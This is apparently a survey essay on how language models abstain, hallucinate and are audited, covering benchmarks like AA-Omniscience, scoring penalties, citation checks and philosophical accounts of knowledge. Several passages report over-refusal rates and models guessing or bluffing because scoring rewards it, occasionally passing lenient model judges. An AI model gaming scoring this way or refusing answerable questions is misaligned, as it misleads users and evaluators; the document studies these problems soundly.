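Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model with irrelevant documents in the prompt, training it to answer from memory if it could do so correctly and to decline otherwise. This reduced over-refusal from 35.5% to 27.0%. They then added a step that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to decide whether it should use them, ignore them or abstain. In the hardest case, where every document is irrelevant, this step reduced the fine-tuned model's over-refusal to 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for a simple uncertainty cut-off.

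### How well deployed assistants match their sources

Early tests of assistants that search the web found serious citation problems. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, which found that 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support from the sources.

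Their own measurement of Google's summaries, from March and April 2026, is much more favourable. They ran 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,583 summaries, and checked 98,020 claims. Of these, 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages they could read, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were about points on which the cited pages disagreed. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%.

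Agnoli and colleagues' estimate for health questions in September 2026 was only 56.7%. The difference from Xu and colleagues' estimate probably comes more from the methods than from any change in Google's product. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, split sentences into single facts and accepted support from any page the summary cited. Agnoli and colleagues used longer, more complicated medical questions and checked each whole statement against the pages cited for it, so a statement that combined two facts failed if the pages supported only one of them. Their method is closer to what a reader experiences when following a citation.

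The health summaries were also no more cautious when they lacked sources. About 21% of their statements were factual claims with no citation. Summaries with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). A system that abstained when it had no source would have withheld these.

Medical summaries with a larger share of supported statements were not better answers. Agnoli and colleagues graded each summary against criteria written by physicians and found a correlation of 0.01 between the share of its statements that were supported and its score for accuracy and completeness. Summaries without any citations scored about as well as the rest. Supported statements may still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones, because the summaries lost most of their accuracy points for omissions, which a source check does not measure. But outright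 errors were also common. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries answering those questions contained such a claim.

Chatbots may handle false sources better than the AI summaries above search results do. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested both on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and the summaries did worse.

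### Whether passing through a tool adds warrant

The judge is usually another language model, so it is unclear how strongly its approval supports an answer. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that passing a claim through a tool does not in itself give it any warrant, meaning grounds for believing it. They hold that warrant consists of observations and rules for drawing conclusions from them, and that a step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, independently validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. They use "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly warranted claim goes through a tool that adds neither, and the system treats the result as strongly warranted.

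In one example, an AI agent consults a "risk expert" tool, which is only another language model. The tool returns "High risk", and the software records this as an observation, as it would a sensor reading. The agent then bases its recommendation on that observation.

Their main theorem concerns systems that treat all tool outputs as observations and let model-written statements affect which claims the system may assert. They argue that circular justification is inevitable in such a system, because one model-written statement can be used to justify asserting another. A better model would not help, since it would still produce statements rather than observations. They propose labeling each tool by type so that the system never counts a language model's output as an observation.

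The argument is strongest against a second model that only gives its opinion, whereas a source check also brings in a document. Romanchuk and Bondar count the result of a database query as a new observation, so by their own definition retrieval can add warrant. A web page is closer to testimony than to a sensor reading, but an independent author's agreement is still evidence. The judge's reading of the page is still a model's output, though, and it adds nothing if the judge answers from memory instead of using the page. Agnoli and colleagues raise the similar possibility that the model behind Google's summaries writes the answer first and then looks for pages to cite.

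Passing a check is stronger evidence that a claim is true when true claims pass much more often than false ones. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and the check passes 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Then 48 true claims and 4 false ones pass, so a passing claim has a 92% chance of being true, up from 60%. If the check passed 80% of both kinds, perhaps because the judge makes the same errors as the first model, the chance would stay at 60%.

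This also counts against the claim that a better judge cannot help. If a judge passes fewer false claims, its approval is stronger evidence, whether or not the system labels the verdict an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that a good test record is not a validated rule of inference, but doctors rely on blood tests largely because those tests have good records.

Checking an answer against several sources helps less when the sources are not independent. Ten pages that copy the same press release provide little more evidence than one, and a page written by a language model may repeat the error the check is meant to catch.

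## Testing accuracy and abstention on held-out questions

Whatever method a developer uses to make a model abstain, the system will still give some wrong answers. An auditor can measure how many by testing it on held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used to train or tune it.

### How an audit works

1. Decide which questions the result should describe, and draw a sample of them.
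2. Fix the reference answers before the system replies.
3. Tell the system that it may abstain.
4. Mark each reply as right, wrong or declined.
5. Report the three counts separately.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built its AA-Omniscience test in a similar way. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped the faulty ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the agent revised it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 last changed, because that tests memory of one web page rather than knowledge of the subject.

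The models answer from memory, without search tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, and to prefer abstaining to a wrong answer. Another language model marks the replies, using a fourth mark, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not precise enough. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, a reply of 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is wrong.

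Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, gets 500 right and 300 wrong, and declines 200. The same three counts give very different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500/1,000 | 50% |
| Coverage | 800/1,000 | 80% |
| Risk | 300/800 | 37.5% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 300/(300 + 200) | 60% |
| Net score | 100 × (500 − 300)/1,000 | 20 |

Artificial Analysis uses the last two measures. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right. A rate of 60% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 60% of those questions, not that 60% of all its answers were false. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so the penalty *L* is 1.

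The hallucination rate can be a poor guide to risk. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 at high effort had 81%, but Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 39% correctly. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, the risk was 58% for Haiku and 56% for GPT-5, so an answer from either model was more likely to be wrong than right.

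None of these measures shows whether the model declined the right questions. The auditor can test this by asking the 200 declined questions again and requiring an answer. If the model gets 40 right, those 40 were over-refusals, but its 20% success rate is far below the 62.5% on the questions it chose to answer, so it tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong. If it gets 125 right, the two rates are equal, and its choice of questions to decline was no better than random.

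### Marking that rewards guessing

Many tests report only accuracy. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues imagine a model A that always signals its uncertainty correctly and never states a falsehood, and a model B that is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B scores higher on accuracy because some of its guesses are right. In the example above, guessing on all 200 declined questions would raise accuracy from 50% to 54%, but it would also increase wrong answers from 300 to 460.

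Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give an honest "I don't know" less credit than a fair reply that contains falsehoods. Four of the ten use a language model to mark answers, and it may sometimes accept a bluff. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests cannot offset these problems, because developers optimize for the main tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that reward models, which score replies during training, can also encourage guessing if they favour long, confident replies.

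They propose changing the existing tests to state the penalty in each question. The instructions would give a threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, found by solving Chow's rule for the penalty at that threshold. Some school exams have done something similar, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT.

If the test instructions don't state the penalty for wrong answers, a harsher penalty favors models that abstain more often, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. An auditor can check whether it does so by running the same questions at thresholds of, say, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and comparing the error rates.

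Scoring models with a stated penalty for wrong answers is better established as a way to measure overconfidence than as a way to reduce it. In a 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models the penalty, but all four still scored below zero at the higher penalties. To do better, the models would have had to learn from such scores in training.

There is also reason to doubt how much test scoring causes models to guess. Developers all face the same popular tests, yet the hallucination rates of recent frontier models on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to 59%. Jha and colleagues found that changing the reward for abstaining during training shifts the balance between right and wrong answers, so incentives matter. But a developer can evidently train a cautious model before the rest of the field changes its tests.

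Kalai and colleagues concede that the three categories are also a simplification. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. A model can also respond to uncertainty by hedging, omitting a detail or asking what the user meant. They also consider it impractical to match the penalty to the harm an error would cause, because the harm depends on the application and the users.

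Some test designers have begun to give credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis now lets models decline to answer the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. The firm also counts AA-Omniscience towards its overall ranking of models.

### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have an answer. Users also ask questions that nobody can answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 datasets to test these, including questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises, subjective answers or outdated information. It tested 20 models, none newer than mid-2025, and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning models to reason at length made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such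 training covers.

A likely reason is that developers train reasoning on problems that all have answers. In the *TruthRL* experiments, rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention. The models may still recognize unanswerable questions, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but do not express it by abstaining. The *Abstain-R1* results suggest that training can correct much of this failure to abstain, though over-refusal remained a problem.

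An audit should include both answerable and unanswerable questions and report the results separately. Suppose a test has 500 questions of each kind and a model declines 90% of each. Reporting only that it correctly declined 450 unanswerable questions would hide that it attempted just 50 of the answerable ones.

### Current results on AA-Omniscience

The current version of the test, v1.1, has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers each question once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version in October, after removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones, and correcting those that were ambiguous or had errors. Net scores fell by two points on average. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort barely changed, from 51% when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it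 in early September to 50% on the new version. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

On November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore more likely to guess than GPT-6 Astra. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

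Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's leaderboard, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Its share of wrong answers must then be about 12%. The table gives the results of similar calculations for four models. They are approximate because the published figures are rounded, and the risk leaves out partial answers.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Risk | Hallucination rate |
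|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, but its answers are wrong less often than those of Claude Opus 5.5 because it answers more questions correctly. Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. On these figures, Fable scores highest for penalties up to almost 3, Carbon from there to about 4, and Argon above that.

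The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. At medium effort, Carbon's hallucination rate was 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard, compared with 11% at high effort. Developers also name the settings differently. "High" is Argon's top setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so its result is comparable with those of other models at "max".

A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Neither model is likely to know many facts that only experts know.

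The firm's overall index can fall when a model answers more questions correctly and makes no new errors. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model like Fable that gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90, earns 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 120/210) = 10.04 points. If it correctly answered ten of the questions it used to decline, with no new errors, it would earn 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 120/200) = 10.00 points. The score falls because the 120 errors become a larger share of the questions the model did not get right. The net score, by contrast, would rise from 67 to 68.

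### Developers' own figures

Developers also publish hallucination rates, which can be hard to compare with outside tests. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed this to 2% and lowered the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to archived copies reviewed in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. It continued to revise the rate.

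Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same time. Both sets of figures indicate a large improvement, and they can differ without either being wrong. If a model gets 960 of 1,000 fairly easy questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, it gives wrong answers to 2% of the questions. Its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' definition is 50%, because the denominator is only the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. A reader can't interpret such a rate without knowing the denominator and how hard the questions were.

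### Answers that change from day to day

Most auditors ask each question once, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day. Full Fact tested for this over ten weeks, with staff marking several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers for consistency, factuality, timeliness, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, though in one of them a model abandoned a coherent answer.

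In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked described an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving wrong answers. Because the trial used claims that were already misleading people, the count reflects failures on difficult news rather than how often chatbots are wrong in general.

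An audit's total score can be stable even when many individual answers are not. Jackson and colleagues tested a sample of models ten times and found that their net scores hardly changed. Suppose a model is right half the time on 600 of 3,000 questions and answers the rest consistently. Its number of correct answers typically varies by about √(600 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 12 from run to run, or 0.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. Yet a user who asks one of those 600 questions twice has an even chance of getting one right answer and one wrong one. To find such questions, the auditor has to ask every question several times.

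### From the sample to the users

A system may still make errors even if a test finds none. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly sampled answers and finds no errors. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1%, using the same Clopper–Pearson bound that developers use to certify a cut-off. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error. A system that answers 30% of questions needs about 1,000 questions to produce 300 answers.

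Results for individual topics are less certain than the overall result. In the example with 300 errors among 800 answers, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 34% to 41%. If the auditor divided those answers equally among 42 topics, each topic would have about 19, and its interval would extend about 22 percentage points on either side of its result. A developer who wants to know the risk for drug doses needs a few hundred questions on that topic.

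These calculations assume that the marks are correct. A lenient marker makes the bound too low, as it does for a filter. Artificial Analysis originally chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as its marker because that model agreed with human marking better than three alternatives did, but it can still make mistakes.

They are also reliable only if the model has not seen the questions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example had leaked into the training data and the model got all of them right. If those 100 were typical of the test, the counts would change from 500 right, 300 wrong and 200 declined to 550, 270 and 180. Accuracy would rise to 55% and risk would fall to 33%, although the model would be no better on new questions. The hallucination rate would stay at 60%, so it would not reveal the leak.

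Artificial Analysis keeps its main set of questions private and publishes a smaller one. When v1.1 launched, 86 models had almost the same net scores on both sets, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. The firm had adjusted the new public set to give results consistent with the private one, so this agreement is weaker evidence against leakage than it would otherwise be. The comparison will be more useful for models trained after the launch. If one does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public questions were probably in its training data.

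An audit measures one version of a model at one setting, and the rise from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra shows how quickly a result can become outdated. Ordinary use also differs from the test, since users rarely tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, and many chatbots search the web, which AA-Omniscience does not allow. Its designers chose questions that only an expert could answer and discarded easy ones, so a model's accuracy on everyday questions should be higher. Jackson and colleagues warn that their comparisons of models may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

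A change in the mix of questions alone can invalidate a result. Suppose 2% of a system's answers to common questions are wrong, as are 30% of its answers about local law. If 90% of the answers in the audit are to common questions and the rest are about local law, the measured risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. At a law firm where half of the answers are about local law and half are to common questions, the risk is 16%.

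## Whether an answer that passes outside checks expresses knowledge

Under the knowledge norm, speakers may assert only what they know. An audit can show that 95% of a system's answers are right, but lucky guesses are sometimes right too. Whether a right answer counts as knowledge depends on what knowledge requires besides truth.

### Reliable processes and safe answers

The most direct case for counting answers that pass outside checks as knowledge comes from reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observes that guesswork and wishful thinking often lead to error, while perception and memory mostly lead to truth. He concludes that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it far away, because people make fewer mistakes about what they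 see up close. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

On this theory, a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it can't defend it. Goldman describes someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief and has since forgotten the evidence. She can't say why she holds the belief, but it is still justified. A language model that answers "Canberra" but can't identify the documents it learned this from is in a similar position.

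*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as reliable transmitters of information that people have already reasoned out, but denies that they can justify it by reflective standards. Goldman could accept this, since his theory does not require reflection. But the paper also points out that models reproduce errors in their training data, which does matter on his theory. Memory preserves justification only if the original belief was justified, and Goldman holds that knowledge requires a sound history from start to finish. If a model learns an invented date from a web page and the date happens to be correct, its answer will match the reference answer but lack the sound history Goldman requires.

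Other philosophers put the requirement in terms of safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard hold that someone knows a truth only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Australia's capital could hardly have been a different city when a model answered, so the risk is that the model could easily have given a different answer. If slightly rewording the question would often have produced "Sydney", the model was lucky to say "Canberra".

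Knowledge may not strictly require safety. In one counterexample, Judy directs party guests down the left road. If Michael turns up, she will give him the same directions and then get the host to move the party. One guest, who almost came disguised as Michael but didn't, follows her directions. He seems to know where the party is, although his belief could easily have been false. An unsafe answer is therefore strong evidence that knowledge is missing, but not proof.

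### Fifty wrong answers in a thousand

Suppose a filter lets through 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and nobody can tell which are which. The 50 wrong answers are not knowledge because they are false, and according to the lottery objection, the other 950 may not be knowledge either. If the odds alone do not entitle anyone to tell a lottery ticket holder that she lost, then a system is not entitled to assert an answer just because it comes from a batch that is 95% right. The same objection would apply if the error rate fell to one in 10,000, since that would be like a lottery with more tickets.

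Several philosophers deny that it is always improper to say, on the odds alone, that a lottery ticket lost, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others think the statement sounds wrong because it violates general principles of conversation. If either group is right, the lottery is poor evidence that a 95% answer falls short of knowledge.

A more useful reply accepts the intuition about lotteries but denies that answers are like tickets. Nothing about a particular ticket bears on whether it won, whereas answers from the same model can have very different origins. Two systems could produce the same batch:

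- System A gives 900 answers that it has learned well and would get right on nearly every attempt. The other 100 are guesses with an even chance of being right, and 50 of them are.
- System B has a 95% chance of being right on each of its 1,000 answers, and would get a different 50 wrong on another day.

Systems A and B both have an error rate of 5%. But of system A's 950 right answers, 900 could not easily have been wrong, and 50 were lucky guesses. Each of system B's right answers had a one in 20 chance of coming out wrong. The lottery objection applies to system B's answers and to system A's guesses, but not to system A's 900 well-learned answers.

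The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, a process's record over many uses, from local reliability, which concerns situations close to the one at hand. A filter's error rate measures global reliability. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge requires both kinds, so on that account a low error rate across a batch is not enough to show that an answer in it expresses knowledge.

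Sam Carter's theory of assertion can explain why the origin of an answer matters. Carter argues that how assertable a statement is depends on how normal its truth would be given the speaker's evidence, not on how probable it is. A lottery ticket will probably lose, but winning would be no more abnormal than losing, since some ticket has to win. If a model got a fact wrong after learning it from thousands of accurate documents, however, something would have to have gone wrong. A well-learned answer could therefore be more assertable than the claim that a ticket will lose, even if the claim about the ticket is more probable.

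### Testing whether an answer is well learned

If a model has learned a fact well, it should give the same right answer when the wording or context changes slightly. Many right answers fail this test. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but models switched between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Failure rates were even higher among questions that a model had answered correctly in their original wording.

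Models often answered correctly with at least one wording, which Faghih and colleagues take to suggest that models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) more cautiously treats such failures as a practical sign of unstable knowledge, because it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows a fact. The difference matters for assertion because a model may have stored a fact and still give an unsafe answer, much as a person with a name on the tip of her tongue may say the right one by luck.

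Whether a model answers correctly can depend on context as much as on wording. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested models on the same factual questions in simple and complex queries. Accuracy fell from 51% for facts early in a response to 30% for later ones. An answer that passes a test of short questions may therefore be unreliable in the middle of a long reply.

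A stability test also needs many trials. If 20 rewordings all produce the same answer, a developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such rewordings would change the answer.

An answer can stay the same when the question is reworded and still be wrong. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 accepted answers survive rewording, and 20 of those are wrong. The error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%. Taken alone, the lower rate only improves the odds that an answer is correct, but the test also shows that each surviving answer did not depend on an accident of wording. The developer still needs reference answers or sources to find the 20 consistent errors.

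A stable and true answer can also be lucky if the model gives the same answer to similar questions where it is false. For example, a model might answer that a minor Portuguese poet was born in Lisbon because it gives that answer for every Portuguese poet it has little information about. If this poet was born there, rewording the question won't reveal the problem, but asking about similar poets from Porto and Coimbra will. A test of safety therefore has to include similar questions that the model would answer in the same way, as well as other versions of the same question.

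*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) instead uses models' explanations to judge whether their successes are lucky. It borrows Sosa's distinction between an accurate performance, which succeeds, and an apt one, which succeeds through competence. It counts a correct action as luck if the model explains it incorrectly. An incorrect explanation is weaker evidence of luck than a failed stability test. Goldman mentions people with exceptional abilities who cannot report the mental operations they use, and their inability to explain an answer does not make it a guess.

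### A counterfactual measure of warrant

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turn the idea behind safety into a graded test. They study recommendations that have no reference answer, such as which of two options a manager should choose. They ask how far the situation can change before the model changes its advice, using four levels of test:

1. Put the same prompt to the model several times.
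2. Reorder the options or reword the prompt without changing the decision.
3. Make the situation more specific in various reasonable ways.
4. Move to a broader or related situation.

Advice that changes at either of the first two levels gets no warrant. Advice that fails at the third level gets conditional warrant, and advice that fails only at the fourth gets basic warrant. Advice that passes all four gets strong warrant.

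Vardi and Sedoc checked these grades against 40 prompts whose proper grades experts had assigned or confirmed in advance. For all six models, the average grade never fell as the experts' grade rose, and a statistical test supported the trend for five. On a separate set of 100 prompts, people agreed more with each other about choices that received higher grades. This held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six. The grades also contained information that the models' stated confidence did not.

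The test measures only whether the model keeps its preference, and people can agree on something false, so a persistent bias could count as strongly warranted. The first two levels apply easily to factual questions. The others need care because the right answer may change with the situation. For example, a shop that opens on Sundays may close on Easter Sunday, so a model should change its answer for that day. Testers also have to decide which changes are reasonable. Vardi and Sedoc leave "reasonable" undefined, as Williamson and Sosa do with "closeness", but insist that testers decide this independently of whether the advice stays the same.

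### Which class of answers the test represents

Every answer belongs to many classes with different error rates, and reliabilists must specify which class's error rate to use. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Her belief results from a visual process, from a process of judging trees by leaf shape, and from a process of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case glass. Vision is fairly reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions generally isn't. Whether reliabilism implies that her belief is justified therefore depends on how the process is described.

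An auditor faces the same choice. Suppose a model gives the correct dose of a common painkiller, and tests produce these results:

| Class of accepted answers | Right |
|---|---|
| All subjects | 95% |
| Medicine | 92% |
| Drug doses | 80% |
| Doses of common painkillers | 99% |

With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 0.9. The system should withhold this answer if the relevant class is drug doses in general, but give it if that class is ignored. A developer picks a class by choosing a test set, and can do so without noticing. Choosing the narrowest possible class doesn't solve the problem because, as Goldman observed, a class with a single member is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, so every lucky guess would count as the product of a completely reliable process.

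Goldman tentatively suggested using only classes that do not depend on a belief's content, because otherwise believing whatever the Pope asserts would count as a perfectly reliable process if the Pope were infallible. For a model, this restriction seems to give the wrong result. It would rule out "drug doses" as a class and leave the 95% figure for all subjects, even for a developer who had found that the model was bad at doses.

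Conee and Feldman require the class of beliefs over which reliability is measured to be chosen by a general principle, to fit plausible judgments about which beliefs are justified, and to make justification depend on reliability itself. A theory that picked "beliefs based on adequate evidence" would fail the last requirement, because evidence, not reliability, would determine whether a belief is justified. They argue that no class drawn from common sense, science or conversational context meets all three requirements.

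Science may help more with models, because researchers can examine their internal workings. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, suggest looking for what distinguishes mechanisms that recall a fact from those that guess. The study of short and long answers provides some evidence that mechanisms matter. Facts that a model handled consistently also involved more similar internal mechanisms, and measures of this similarity predicted consistency with 78% accuracy. Conee and Feldman would object that a single process falls under several scientific kinds. A recall mechanism can also produce a falsehood that the model has learned.

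Bishop argues that some version of this problem affects every plausible theory of justification, so a critic of outside validation who prefers another theory will probably face it too. But a developer who defends an answer by citing an error rate still has to choose which class of questions the rate covers, and some choices are clearly worse than others. For example, a hospital that has separate results for drug doses has no good reason to judge answers about doses by the average for all subjects.

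### Whether the model has to believe its answer

Most accounts of knowledge require belief, and it is unclear whether language models believe anything. Fierro and colleagues translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a model could meet. In their simplest sense of belief, a model believes a statement if its confidence in the statement is high compared with the alternatives. In a stricter sense, it must also believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. A model could meet the simple condition and fail the strict one if it answers that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami but also that he plays in the Spanish league.

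No person meets the strict condition either, since nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs. A more practical definition in the paper requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. A developer can test this by asking about Messi's league and country as well as his club. Much research on what models know, however, credits a model with a fact once it completes a single sentence correctly. Most of the outside checks described so far also grade one answer at a time.

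*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the question of belief by judging outputs on the evidence available to the system. It counts the output "The capital of France is Paris" as a knowledge claim, whatever is happening inside the model. The output "Your package arrives Tuesday" is unjustified if the model has no access to tracking data. This is a workable way to criticize a system, but it requires sufficient evidence instead of knowledge.

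In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) argues that speakers need good reason to believe what they assert, but need not believe it. She gives the example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution without believing in it. Such statements are now called selfless assertions. If Lackey is right, a model's lack of beliefs would not by itself make its assertions improper.

The comparison with the teacher is imperfect because she understands the evidence for evolution, and that understanding makes it reasonable for her to believe it. Outside checks show whether a model's answer is right, but seldom whether the model can use the evidence for it.

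Lackey's case also does not show that an answer without belief can express knowledge. If the teacher speaks properly without knowing, the knowledge norm is false, and a model's answers might be proper without meeting it. Some defenders of the norm reply that the teacher does believe what she says, or that she is asserting something else, such as a claim about what the scientific evidence supports. Others reply that she knows that humans evolved even though she does not believe it. Only this last reply would help a model without beliefs to meet the norm.

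In *From objections to KNA*, Ferreira Filho (2025) uses the case to argue that a norm of assertion should concern what the hearer needs. Outside checks fit this approach better, because they can establish whether answers inform users correctly without determining what the model believes. But a new form of the lottery objection applies here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, García-Carpintero's version of the norm requires that the assertion put the audience in a position to know. A user who receives one of the 1,000 accepted answers, and cannot tell whether it is one of the 50 wrong ones, may not be in a position to know.

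### Jülich's certificate rule

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a stricter condition for matters that affect people's health, liberty, legal status or public debate. On these matters, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined" and give the reason. The certificate normally combines a checkable result about the system's own computation with public evidence, and states where that evidence came from and what it covers. The developer must not have sole control of the check.

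In Jülich's fictional example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a minister behaved corruptly. The chatbot scores how well the public record supports the charge, and may assert it if the score is at least 0.7. At first, the record contains only press reports and leaked documents. The chatbot can establish only that the score lies between 0.42 and 0.81, so it returns "Undetermined". An ordinary system might have calculated a single score of 0.73 and told the citizen that corruption was likely. After a congressional committee publishes a report based on sworn testimony and internal letters, the range narrows to between 0.76 and 0.84, and the chatbot may say that the charge is now assertible.

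Jülich accepts probabilities as part of a certificate but not as a substitute for one, for several reasons. Many statistical guarantees hold for a distribution or a reference class, not for the specific claim. They also do not determine when an unhedged assertion meets a publicly declared standard of evidence. Finally, a system's right to assert something should change when the public record changes, not merely because a confidence score has moved.

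His point about reference classes is close to the generality problem, and the rule only partly solves it. A certificate must state its scope, so critics can challenge the choice of class, but the stated class may still be wrong. Jülich also allows certificates to include calibration or conformal guarantees, which have their own reference classes.

A certified claim can be false, so a certificate does not guarantee knowledge. Goldman's theory does not require one for knowledge either, since the person who has forgotten her evidence still knows but could not produce a certificate. Jülich accepts that his rule is closer to a justification norm than to Williamson's knowledge norm. A certificate gives the hearer something to check, unlike a bare answer, even one from a highly reliable source.

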